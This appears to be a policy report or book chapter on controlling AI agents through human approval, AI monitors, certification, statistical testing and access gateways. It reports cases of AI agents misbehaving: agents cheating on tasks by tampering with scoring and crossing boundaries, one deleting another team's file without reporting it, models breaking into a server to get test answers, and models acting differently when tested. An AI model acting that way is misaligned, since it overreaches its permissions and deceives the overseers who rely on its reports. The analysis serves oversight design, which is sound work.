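The detector in the earlier example flagged about 274 of an agent's 10,000 daily actions. Reviewing them at two minutes each takes about nine hours, more than six and a half of which are spent on false alarms. If one person can manage six hours of careful review a day, they get through 180 requests, so the queue grows by 94 a day and reaches 470 after five days.

Two reviewers could keep up. But requiring approval for all 10,000 actions would take about 333 hours of review a day, or about 56 reviewers working six hours each. Pausing about 22% of actions, the rate for Waghmare and Sufi's cautious gate, would take about 73 hours a day.

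Reviewers under pressure will probably speed up. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people using the ordinary prompt took a median of 16 seconds per decision and approved 55% of the forbidden actions. At that pace, one person could clear the day's 274 requests in about 75 minutes. If five of those requests were real mistakes, nearly three would be approved at that rate.

Adding approval requests can therefore make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers who tire with each request, and finds that the safest policy is to send them only some actions. This result comes from a model, not a study of people, but Anthropic's experiment points the same way. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Google DeepMind work that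 anticipates attackers deliberately wearing reviewers down or misleading them with harmless-looking summaries.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. If requests exceed it, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. Without such a rule, reviewers are likely to read less or turn off the approval prompts. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. An approval step is a hard gate only if its users can't switch it off, so the operator has to lock the setting.

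A company can also cut the number of approval requests by letting an agent act freely inside a sandbox. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that doing this with Claude Code reduced prompts by 84%. This is safe only if the sandbox is configured correctly, and several of the 2026 testing incidents involved misconfigured sandboxes.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a formula for how much to review. If *c* is the cost of reviewing one action, *h* the expected harm from an unreviewed one, and *β* the rate at which unreviewed errors spread into later actions, the best share of actions to leave unreviewed is:

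*a* = (*c* − *h*) / (2*βh*)

The formula applies when its result lies between 0 and 1. With the book's illustrative numbers, a company should review about a fifth of actions when the harm is a third of the review cost, and over 90% when the harm is four-fifths of that cost. When the harm exceeds the review cost, the company should review everything. The formula usefully shows that the answer depends on the stakes, but it assumes that reviewed actions cause no harm. The experiments above contradict that assumption and suggest that reviewing everything makes each review worse.

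### Mandatory approval or the ability to intervene

The six cyber agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions before an agent takes them, and Singapore's framework recommends the same for high-stakes or irreversible steps. Anthropic argues that it is too early to mandate particular forms of supervision. It says that requiring approval for every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and advises policymakers to ask whether people can monitor agents effectively and intervene. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires that people can oversee and override high-risk systems, is partly compatible with this view.

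Anthropic sells agents and benefits when they run longer without stopping, but the evidence on fatigue mostly supports its objection to requiring approval for every action. The evidence supports its alternative less well. Wu and colleagues found that 57% of developers watched their agents' output and intervened when needed. Their most common reason was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%). Only 34% had intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command.

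People may also not have time to intervene, so the right to do so is worth very little when an action is quick and irreversible. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) warns that users may get control back only after consequential actions have started or finished, and that an agent may continue even after they try to interrupt it.

The two sides are fairly close. The agencies don't ask for approval of every action, and Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. The main uncertainty is whether people pay attention when requests are rare. The 39% rejection rate for plans is encouraging, though people may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, not because it's dangerous. The 17% catch rate early in Anthropic's test sessions is discouraging, because those testers had seen few prompts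 and still approved most of the dangerous commands. Fewer requests are probably necessary but not enough, because reviewers also need to see the consequences of what they approve.

A reasonable division would depend on how quickly an action does damage and whether anyone can repair it:

| Type of action | Suitable rule | Example at the water company |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo and confined to the company's own systems | No approval, but a log | Drafting an order for chemicals |
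| Slow to cause harm and possible to correct | A person monitors and can intervene | Changing the overnight pumping schedule |
| Many small steps toward one goal | Approval of the plan, with a cap on changes | Correcting customers' addresses |
| Hard or impossible to undo, but able to wait | Approval of the exact action | Paying a supplier's new account |
| Dangerous to delay | A response that people approved in advance | Closing a valve on a burst main |

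Anthropic's Claude Code lets users edit and approve the whole plan before the agent acts. This focuses their attention on the overall strategy, where they tend to want it. But an agent can depart from its plan, so any irreversible step would still need separate approval.

### Approval by a second AI system

If people get tired, another AI system can check each action instead. Since August, Claude Code has done this by default for many customers. It lets the agent read files and edit the current project freely, and sends riskier actions to a separate model. A quick first check errs toward blocking, and a slower second check reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the checking model so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the decision goes to a person. If no person is available, the run ends.

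This check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with 1,053 testers. It stopped 800 commands that the testers had approved and missed only six that they had stopped. Adding the testers' review to the check would therefore have raised the number of commands caught only from 937 to 943.

The check did less well on harder cases. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, a user's request to "clean up" some work doesn't authorise the agent to erase its history. Anthropic says the check is no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

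AI reviewers are much weaker at judging whether work is correct. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had ten models review correct and incorrect versions of the same code. The lenient models accepted 77–95% of the incorrect versions, and the strict ones rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. At the water company, a second model might well stop a command that deletes every customer record, yet approve a plausible but wrong dose of chlorine.

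Some checks don't need a language model. Hossain and colleagues built software that tracks which data went into each file and blocks actions that break the user's stated restrictions. With one test agent, it cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 43% to 5%, while completed harmless tasks fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. The software depends on complete records of what the agent did. When some were missing, blocking every uncertain case reduced completed harmless tasks to 77%.

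Automated checks are therefore most useful before human review, when they can block clear violations and approve routine work. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* does roughly this, relying on the automatic check for personal coding but manually reviewing work that affects other teams.

### Testing the reviewers

A company can say that a person approves every payment even if that person never reads the requests. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends testing whether reviewers actually assess proposals by measuring how long they take and how often they edit or reject proposals, and by checking a sample of their decisions.

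None of these measures is conclusive, since a low rejection rate could mean a careless reviewer or a good agent. A more direct test is to plant bad requests among the real ones and have software block any planted request the reviewer approves. By the same arithmetic as for clean test runs, a reviewer who catches all 30 planted errors probably misses fewer than about 10% of similar errors. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or retraining. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without reviewing any better.

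They recommend that reviewers also regularly do the underlying work without AI. At the water company, engineers would plan some nights' pumping themselves so that they can still recognise a bad plan. This requires some of the labour the agent was meant to save.

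## Certifying an agent before it gets access

Human approvers check one action at a time, often in a hurry. Certification moves much of the checking to before the agent gets an account. It works as a hard limit if the system's owner refuses every agent that lacks a certificate.

Suppose the water company wants an agent to order treatment chemicals and pay about 40 invoices a day, but requires it to be certified first. Someone has to define what the certificate covers. The developer then submits an argument that the agent is safe for this job, and an independent examiner tests the agent. If it passes, the examiner issues a certificate with conditions, and the company and the examiner monitor the agent in use.

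### Defining what is certified

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates that would each cover one set of technical specifications, such as the model, prompts and tools, and one operating environment. Adding a tool that can change a database, for example, would invalidate the certificate.

For the purchasing agent, the description would need at least five parts:

- **Model:** the exact version, since a product name can cover several.
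- **Instructions:** the text that the developer and the company give the agent, along with the rest of its harness.
- **Tools:** an invoice reader, an order form and a way to request payments.
- **Permissions:** payments of up to $5,000 to suppliers on an approved list.
- **Setting:** the company's purchasing network, where the only text from outside is suppliers' email.

The best evidence for naming the exact model comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security start-up Gray Swan. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this test puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary.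 In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
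| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, and Google's three models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. A certificate for "an agent built on Gemini" would therefore give very little information about how often the agent cheats. If these rates carried over to the purchasing agent, it would cheat about once every three days with the best model and about 25 times a day with the worst.

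These results may not carry over, because Gray Swan chose the scenarios and most cheating doesn't endanger anyone. An agent's behavior also depends on more than its model. OpenAI found that its models were far less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and harness of its public product. A tracker of models can help a company choose which agent to submit, but it can't replace a test of the complete agent.

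### Requirements for a specific task

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026), an economic theory of agents that act inside people's online accounts, also proposes tying each certificate to a task. A certificate to compare products wouldn't let an agent pay for them, and one to summarise messages wouldn't let it send any. Requirements would be stricter for taking actions than for handling information, and stricter still if an action is irreversible, involves significant money, has legal effects or could harm third parties.

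Zhang and Xu list six areas that an examiner should be able to verify. The last column applies them to the water company.

| Area | Requirement | Possible check on the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | The agent reads only the data its task needs | Can it open payroll records? |
| System load | It obeys limits on how often it may send or repeat requests | What does it do when the payment system is slow? |
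| Authorisation | It acts with the user's explicit permission and within the user's own rights | Can an email persuade it to pay an unlisted supplier? |
| Records | It keeps reliable logs of permissions, actions and confirmations | Can an accountant reconstruct a payment from the log? |
| Security | Its provider can detect abnormal behaviour, suspend the agent and report incidents | How long does suspension take after someone steals a password? |
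| Accountability | Its provider accepts responsibility for actions outside the agent's scope | Who repays a payment to the wrong account? |

An examiner can check much of this by reading documents and running a few tests. The question about email is much harder to check because it concerns how the agent responds to text that nobody has written yet.

Zhang and Xu's certificate also differs from a hard gate because it gives the agent a right to enter. An online shop couldn't refuse a certified agent merely because it was software. This rule is meant to stop platforms from using safety as an excuse to shut out agents that compete with their own products. It's reasonable for customers who already have accounts at a shop. But a water company should remain free to keep even a certified agent away from its pumps, since nobody outside the company has a right to run them.

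### The safety case and the autonomy case

Feng and colleagues describe four components of a safety case for an agent, which is like the one California requires for self-driving cars: objectives, arguments that the agent meets them, evidence, and the scope within which the argument holds. One objective for the purchasing agent might be that money goes only to accounts that an employee has approved. The argument could be that the payment system rejects all other accounts. The evidence would be the system's settings and a record of attempts to get around them, and the scope would exclude company credit cards, which use another system.

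This argument depends mostly on the payment system, so it would still hold if the agent's behaviour changed. A safety case that relied on the agent recognising fraud would need far more testing.

Feng and colleagues add an "autonomy case", which has the same structure but a narrower purpose. It has to show that the agent behaves at a particular autonomy level and no higher. The evidence could include records of occasions when the agent could have paid without a required signature but waited for it.

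A developer could prepare both cases together and use one to support the other. For instance, proof that an agent consults its user could be part of the argument that the agent is safe for high-stakes work. The developer would also need evidence that the user reads the requests.

### Testing by an independent body

Under Feng and colleagues' procedure, the developer gives the issuing body a working agent in a private deployment, along with the autonomy case. The body then runs private tests, which makes it harder for a developer to tune an agent to pass them. If the agent satisfies the case, the body issues the certificate, which the developer stores with the agent's metadata so that other developers and agents can read it. If it doesn't, the body asks for a revised agent or case.

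They suggest that the issuer could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as METR, or a company. They compare it most closely to Cloudflare, an internet company that issues certificates to websites that meet basic configuration requirements. Certifying an agent is harder than certifying a website, because software can't check how the agent will respond to every invoice, whereas it can check a website's configuration in seconds.

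Zhang and Xu consider in more detail who should certify agents. The owner of a system knows its weaknesses best but may want to exclude competitors. A government body has less commercial interest but may be too slow to keep up with changes in agents. Zhang and Xu see most promise in independent technical auditors under public oversight, at least where the owner competes with the agents' developers. The water company doesn't sell agents, so it has little reason to be unfairly strict. It's more likely to be too lenient, because it wants the savings and may not have staff who can test an agent.

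Lovejoy (2026), writing for the Internet Security Alliance from the perspective of the IT company Kyndryl, argues for certifying AI before it enters critical infrastructure. Each system would undergo security, resilience and adversarial testing and be checked for legal compliance. Lovejoy says this would scale better than having regulators continuously approve every deployment. That seems right, but Kyndryl sells a registry for agents and an environment for certifying them, so it would profit from a certification requirement.

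Independence doesn't guarantee competence. Irregular was independent of the developers whose models it tested, but its test environments were connected to the internet by mistake. A certifier that tests dangerous behaviour therefore needs someone else to check its containment before testing starts.

### How much testing a claim needs

The earlier rule that *n* clean trials put the failure rate below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence, comes from a short calculation. If an agent fails dangerously with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of *n* clean trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

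(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound on *p* is about 3/*n*. To find how many failure-free trials a claim requires, the examiner divides 3 by the failure rate to be ruled out.

| Claim | Testing needed without a single failure |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 failure in 100 trials | 300 trials |
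| Fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 trials | 3,000 trials |
| Fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 trials | 30,000 trials |
| Fewer than 1 dangerous failure per 100,000 hours | 300,000 hours, or about 34 years |
| Fewer than 1 dangerous failure per 100 million hours | 300 million hours, or about 34,000 years |

It would take the purchasing agent about two years to complete 30,000 trials at 40 invoices a day, so most of the testing would have to use simulated invoices.

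The two claims about hours match the lowest and highest of the four safety integrity levels in IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions. For a function that operates continuously, the lowest level requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and the highest requires fewer than one per 100 million. So an agent that controlled pumps around the clock would need 34 years of operation without a dangerous failure to show by testing alone that it met the failure rate for the lowest level. The standard also has requirements for how engineers design and check the software, so a good test record wouldn't be enough by itself.

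IEC 61508 counts failures per demand for functions that are needed no more than once a year. The lowest level requires a failure probability below one in ten, which takes only about 30 trials without a failure to show. An agent whose only safety function was to close a valve in a rare emergency would therefore be much easier to test than one that ran the pumps every night.

Software can be tested faster than pumps because an examiner can run many copies at once. A thousand simulated pumping stations could together complete 300,000 hours in 300 hours, or less than two weeks. The main difficulty is then making sure the simulation includes the events that cause real failures, such as a sensor that gives plausible but wrong readings.

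### Errors in deciding who passes

Requiring zero failures can exclude good agents. An agent that fails once in 100,000 trials is ten times better than the target of one in 10,000, but it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials. The examiner could allow one failure, but this raises the upper bound on the failure rate from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the test would need about 47,000 trials. The examiner has to choose this rule in advance, because extending a test after every unlucky failure would invalidate the stated confidence level.

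An unsafe agent can also pass by chance. An agent with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing the zero-failure test. If the developer submits ten slightly different versions with the same failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Feng and colleagues allow revised submissions, which is sensible when the developer has fixed a real fault. But certifiers would need to take into account previous failed attempts, including those at other certifiers, or a developer could keep resubmitting a weak agent until it passed.

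Zhang and Xu include such errors in their economic model. They conclude that monitoring, liability and suspension are needed because some agents will be wrongly certified, and appeals and retesting because others will be wrongly rejected. They also show that a certifier who demands more confidence in effect applies a stricter standard than the published one.

Their model has a less comfortable implication for where the standard is set. When the standard asks for more than a developer would otherwise do, the developer invests just enough to pass. In the model, expected risk *K* falls with investment *i* according to:

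*K* = *ρ*₀ / (1 + *ρ*₁*i*)

Here *ρ*₀ is the risk without any investment and *ρ*₁ is how effectively investment reduces it. With their illustrative value of 2 for *ρ*₁, halving the risk takes 0.5 units of investment, cutting it to a tenth takes 4.5, and to a hundredth takes 49.5. These aren't estimates for real agents, but if investment has similarly diminishing returns in practice, developers would probably resist a very strict standard, and certified agents probably wouldn't be much safer than their certificates require.

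### Why agents strain these sums

The calculations assume independent trials, but examiners often repeat the same scenario. If an agent misreads one kind of invoice, it may misread that kind every time. Statisticians adjust for this with an effective number of trials:

*n*(effective) = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

Here *m* is the number of repeats per scenario and *r* is the correlation between them, from 0 to 1. Suppose an examiner runs 300 scenarios 100 times each, and *r* is 0.5. The 30,000 trials provide only as much information as about 594 independent ones, so the upper bound rises from one failure in 10,000 to about one in 200. Writing new scenarios would help much more than repeating old ones, though it's much more expensive.

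Attackers pose a different problem because they search for inputs that make an agent fail. Gray Swan (2025) reported a month-long contest in which people made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times (about 3.4%). The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports that the successful attacks included unauthorised data access and illegal financial transactions, and that every model was broken at least once.

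Newer models were still vulnerable in Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, where 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded. The two contests used different models and rules, so the lower figure doesn't establish that security has improved. The most resistant model, GPT-6.1 Terra, failed in only 0.3% of attempts. But if attempts were independent, a fraudster who sent 1,000 emails to an agent with that failure rate would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A certificate should therefore state how many attempts the examiner allowed and how skilled the attackers were, since an average failure rate on ordinary invoices is almost useless for judging how an agent handles fraud.

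A trial also counts as clean only if the examiner would have noticed a failure. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute used an AI monitor to search models' reasoning and actions for cheating. It refined the monitor and checked it against cases people had found, but still treats the results as lower bounds. NIST, the US government's standards institute, had people confirm each case of successful cheating that its tool found, and also warns that the tool may have missed some. If a monitor detects 80% of dangerous failures, the number of clean trials needed to support the claim of one in 10,000 rises from 30,000 to 37,500.

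NIST also describes agents that solve a test by finding information they wouldn't have in real use. An agent that found the answer key could pass a certification test without being able to do the job. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to get test answers, so an examiner shouldn't assume that an answer key is safe just because it is on another company's server.

Frequent updates make any long test hard to complete. Gray Swan published reports on five new models between November 10 and 18, 2026. A developer that switched to one of them would have a different agent from the one the examiner tested. Krywko describes the same problem in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, where auditors' methods are changing more slowly than the systems they examine. Models may also behave differently when they detect they are being tested, so a clean test record may not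 predict how they behave in real work.

These problems weaken claims about very rare failures more than claims about common ones. An examiner can show with fairly little testing that an agent fails often, and 3,000 varied trials can rule out many poor candidates. When failures must be very rare, certifying the controls around the agent is more practical than certifying the agent itself. A payment system that rejects transfers to unlisted accounts, for example, does one narrow thing, and engineers can inspect its code as well as test it.

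### Conditions and monitoring in use

A certificate for the purchasing agent would need conditions. The certifier could limit it to the named model, the approved suppliers and invoices below $5,000, and require the company to hold each payment for a day before releasing it. The company might also have to keep complete logs and report any payment outside the limits. An expiry date would force a new review, and a serious failure would lead to suspension.

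A certificate's conditions can depend on the amount of evidence. After 3,000 clean and varied trials, the examiner might certify the agent for small payments that the company can still cancel. Real payments would then add to the evidence. One company would need about two years to process 30,000 payments, but ten companies with identical agents could do so in 75 days if they shared their results. The certifier would be well placed to collect these results if companies had to report every failure.

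This only works if the agent stays the same. Changing the model restarts at least part of the count, which gives a company a reason to keep using an older model with a good record. That may be safer in the short run, but the large differences between models in Gray Swan's contest suggest that the older model could be easier to attack.

Lovejoy likewise wants to replace periodic compliance checks with continuous monitoring. Testing and monitoring work better together, because testing can find a dangerous weakness before any money has left the company, and monitoring can detect unusual payments that the tests didn't include.

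### Who could certify an agent today

The EU requires a conformity assessment for high-risk AI systems, but the United States has no general equivalent for agents. Four American efforts could provide parts of one:

| Effort | What it would examine | Status in early December 2026 | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's agent standards | Nothing directly, since NIST writes standards for others to use | In development and voluntary | NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes US industry |
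| Licensed verification organisations | Large AI developers | Proposed in a draft federal bill | Developers could have influence over verifiers that depend on their business |
| The White House accord's auditors | The signatories' internal controls | Six companies have promised to hire them by December 31 | Each company chooses its own auditor |
| AIUC-1 | AI agents | In use as a private scheme | The company behind the standard also has an insurance business |

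In February 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) launched an initiative on standards for AI agents, including their security and how they prove their identity and authority. Common standards would let different certifiers apply the same tests and help a water company compare the certifiers' results. But NIST's work doesn't currently provide a government body that could approve the company's purchasing agent.

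Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Under the draft, CAISI would license "independent verification organizations" to audit frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The audits would look for critical safety incidents, and developers would have to report hazards the organisations found. A violation would carry a civil penalty of $1 million, less than 0.2% of a covered company's revenue.

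The trade group NetChoice objected that the audits and data sharing could expose trade secrets. Public Citizen, a consumer group, thought the rules would fall short without federal staff to enforce them. Others opposed the draft because it would stop states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. In June the sponsors were still collecting comments before formally introducing it. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress starts in January 2027 has to start over.

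If the Act passed, its auditors would examine large developers. They wouldn't examine the prompts, tools and permissions that a water company adds to a developer's model, so the Act wouldn't certify the purchasing agent. The auditors' findings could still be useful evidence in the agent's safety case.

The White House accord, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed on September 29, creates no legal requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The controls should cover models that hack or access systems in unintended ways. Trump was also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety,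 according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies will hire auditors by December 31 and have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. The companies may therefore hire auditors a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. No date has been set for the auditors to finish. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the companies "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by the end of January.

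Some auditors also see gaps in the accord. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor at A-LIGN argues that it needs rules for auditors, partly because careful firms could otherwise lose business to careless ones. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Both work for firms that could gain from stricter rules, and Schellman sells the kind of accredited AI audit that Desai discusses. Their concern is still reasonable, because a company that chooses and pays its auditor can avoid one known for unfavorable reports. Aswad (2026), who works outside the audit business, questions in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will create meaningful oversight.

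AIUC-1 comes closest to what the water company needs, because it is a standard for agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, introduced it in 2025 and combines it with audits and insurance, so the start-up has an interest in persuading more companies to adopt it. But insurance can counteract the usual pressure on certifiers to be lenient, because an insurer that certifies a bad agent may have to pay for the damage. Whether it does depends on who bears the losses and what the policy excludes.

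Zhang and Xu would make certifiers liable for grossly negligent reviews, corrupt certification and unmanaged conflicts of interest. This would give certifiers a financial reason to reject a bad agent even when the developer is paying for the audit. It would also make audits more expensive, and certifiers might refuse to certify agents for waterworks if one mistake could bankrupt them.

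## Enforcing the gate at the point of access

Certification keeps out uncertified agents only if someone refuses them access. The owner of the protected system is often best placed to do this. A developer can withhold its own model, but it can't stop a rival's model or an open-weight one. A regulator can fine a water company for a bad payment, but only after the fact, perhaps months later. The company's payment system can refuse the payment before any money moves, whichever agent sent the request.

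The owner also knows which suppliers it uses and what a normal payment looks like, and it usually bears much of the loss. But some owners don't control their own gates. PocketOS rented its database hosting from Railway, and only Railway could delay deletions made through Railway's API. A small water company may depend on its software supplier in the same way. Some owners will also be too lenient, so a regulator may still need to set a minimum standard.

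### One request, step by step

Suppose the certified purchasing agent tries to pay $4,200 to a chlorine supplier on the approved list. The agent has no password for the payment system. It sends its request to a gateway, software the company runs between the agent and the payment system.

1. **Identify the agent.** The agent proves that it holds a secret key the company issued to it. The gateway looks up the key to find out which agent it belongs to, and which employee and firm answer for that agent.
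2. **Check the certificate.** The gateway confirms that the certificate is still valid and covers this version of the agent and this kind of payment.
3. **Apply the policy.** The company's own rules can be stricter than the certificate. They might require an employee's signature if the supplier changed its bank details this week.
4. **Issue a permission.** The gateway creates a permission that works once, for $4,200 to that account, and expires after a minute.
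5. **Carry out the payment.** The payment software checks that nothing relevant has changed, then uses the permission. The agent never handles it.
6. **Record the result.** The log links the payment to the agent, the certificate and the rule that allowed it.

Someone who steals the single-use permission can only make a payment that the company has already approved. With an ordinary password, they could keep making payments until the company noticed.

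The identity check can't detect a change of model, because a key only shows who holds it. An operator could swap in a cheaper model and keep the key. One remedy is remote attestation, in which a protected part of a computer signs a fingerprint of the software the computer is running, so that the gateway can detect a change. This works best when the whole agent runs on hardware that the gateway can check. If the developer hosts the model elsewhere, the water company may have to trust the developer about which version answered.

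### The Sovereign Assurance Boundary

*Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a detailed design for such a gate, intended mainly for cloud systems. "Sovereign" means the organisation keeps control of its own rules, keys and records. In the paper's main example, an agent investigating an outage tries to open a firewall port.

The agent has no credentials, so it can only propose the change. Software turns the proposal into a typed contract, which is a form with fixed fields. The fields specify the target, the change, the conditions that must hold before and after it, and how to undo it. In this case the contract would add a rule for port 443 to one named firewall group, and the undo step would delete the rule. A vague proposal such as "fix the network" would not contain enough detail to complete the form.

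The software then gathers evidence, such as measurements of the fault and the incident ticket, and computes a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the evidence. Next it scores the contract *C* for consequence:

*R*(*C*) = *αB* + *βP* + *γD* + *δI* + *ηU*

*B* is how many resources and services the change affects, *P* is the extra privileges it needs, *D* is how sensitive the data is, *I* is how hard the change is to undo, and *U* is how uncertain the evidence is. The Greek letters are weights, which security engineers tune by replaying past incidents.

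A weighted sum can hide a single extreme risk. If each term runs from 0 to 10 and all the weights are 0.2, an irreversible deletion that scores 10 on *I* and 1 on every other term gets 2.8, while a change that scores 4 on every term gets 4.0. He and Yu partly deal with this by letting the organisation's policy impose stricter requirements on classes of action, whatever the score.

The score, the policy and any legal constraints place the contract at one of six levels:

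| Level | Example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Running a diagnostic query | The agent can only read |
| 1 | Restarting a batch of services | The agent drafts the contract and a person submits it |
| 2 | Restarting a service that stores no data | An automatic policy check |
| 3 | Adding servers or rolling back a release | Evidence and a vote by automated reviewers |
| 4 | Changing a firewall or exporting logs | The same vote, human signatures and a check for revocation |
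| 5 | Deleting audit logs | Nothing is enough, because no agent may do this autonomously |

If the contract passes, the system signs what He and Yu call a certificate, though it is closer to a permit because it approves one action rather than an agent. The permit lists the contract, the evidence, the policy version, the account to use and the period in which it is valid.

A separate program called the broker holds the credentials. Just before acting, it checks the signature and the time, confirms that nobody has revoked the permit or changed the policy, and compares the live system with the evidence. If an engineer has altered the firewall since the approval, the broker can refuse. The timing of these checks matters because an action that was safe when someone approved it can become dangerous a few minutes later, as in the example of the deleted backups.

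### What the prototype measured

He and Yu built a prototype and gave it 500 proposed changes to cloud systems, software releases and data. Three engineers had labelled each with the correct decision. The prototype processed the set five times, for 2,500 attempts in total.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Median time for a simple policy check | 1.84 milliseconds |
| Median time with automated reviewers | 185 milliseconds |
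| Median time for the broker's check | 0.15 milliseconds |
| Agreement with the engineers on which checks a change needed | 96.8% |
| Reduction in human approvals, compared with approving everything | 68.2% |
| Unsafe changes admitted | 0.4% |

The speed results are the most convincing. Delays this short wouldn't matter for most work, though these figures all exclude time spent waiting for a person.

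The safety result is harder to interpret. If 0.4% is a share of all attempts, the prototype admitted ten unsafe changes, possibly the same two in each of the five rounds. Two failures in 500 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.4%. The prototype would still send nearly a third of these changes to a person, and reviewers asked that often may not read carefully.

The tests ran on one workstation with simulated cloud services and recorded or synthetic evidence. He and Yu discuss ten kinds of threat but report no attempts to break into the prototype. They also list seven alternatives, including ordinary permissions and human approval alone, but give no measurements for them. The results show that the design can run quickly, but not that it is safer than a simpler gate. Both authors are at OpenKedge.io, and the design builds on OpenKedge's own software.

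The design depends on the protected systems accepting changes only from the broker. A broker would have saved PocketOS's database only if Railway had refused the stray token that the agent used. For an operator with years of old passwords and scripts, finding and closing other ways into those systems may take more work than installing the broker.

He and Yu also warn that a series of individually approved steps can add up to a serious failure, but they score only one contract at a time. If the broker can't get up-to-date revocation information, it blocks all changes at levels 3 and 4. That is usually the safe choice, but a network fault could then stop an agent that was trying to repair the network. He and Yu want emergency work to go through the same system with narrower permits, though they accept that an outage may push people to bypass it.

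### Registries and agent profiles

The water company can issue keys to its own agents, but it has no easy way to recognise a supplier's agent that contacts its ordering system. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a proposal from a workshop of 25 people from universities, AI labs, industry and standards and regulatory bodies. An agent would register with a third-party registry, which would link it to a legally responsible person or firm, its principal. The registry would issue the agent a pseudonymous identifier that works like a car's number plate. A stranger couldn't tell from it who the principal is, but could ask the registry to trace the agent if something went wrong.

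The registry could also hold an agent profile listing the underlying model and its evaluations, the agent's provider, its principal, and what the agent has authority to do. Each business would decide how much to check. A shop might ignore identity for a small purchase, while the water company might ask for proof of authority before accepting a large order. A neutral party could keep the sensitive details and release them only through a legal process.

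Hadfield and colleagues say that this needs no new law or government body, because it could build on existing and proposed technical standards. That would make it easier to start. But because businesses may skip the check, it is a hard gate only where an owner refuses every agent without a profile. The profile is also only as reliable as the registry's checks on what operators submit.

Copying also makes agents harder to track and limit. Operators can clone agents, split them into different versions or merge them. Hadfield and colleagues want identifiers that work whether an agent exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 copies of an agent. If they share one identifier, the log can't show which copy made a payment. If each has its own identifier and a limit of $5,000 a day, together they can spend $5 million a day. An owner would therefore need to identify each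 copy but apply the limit to the principal.

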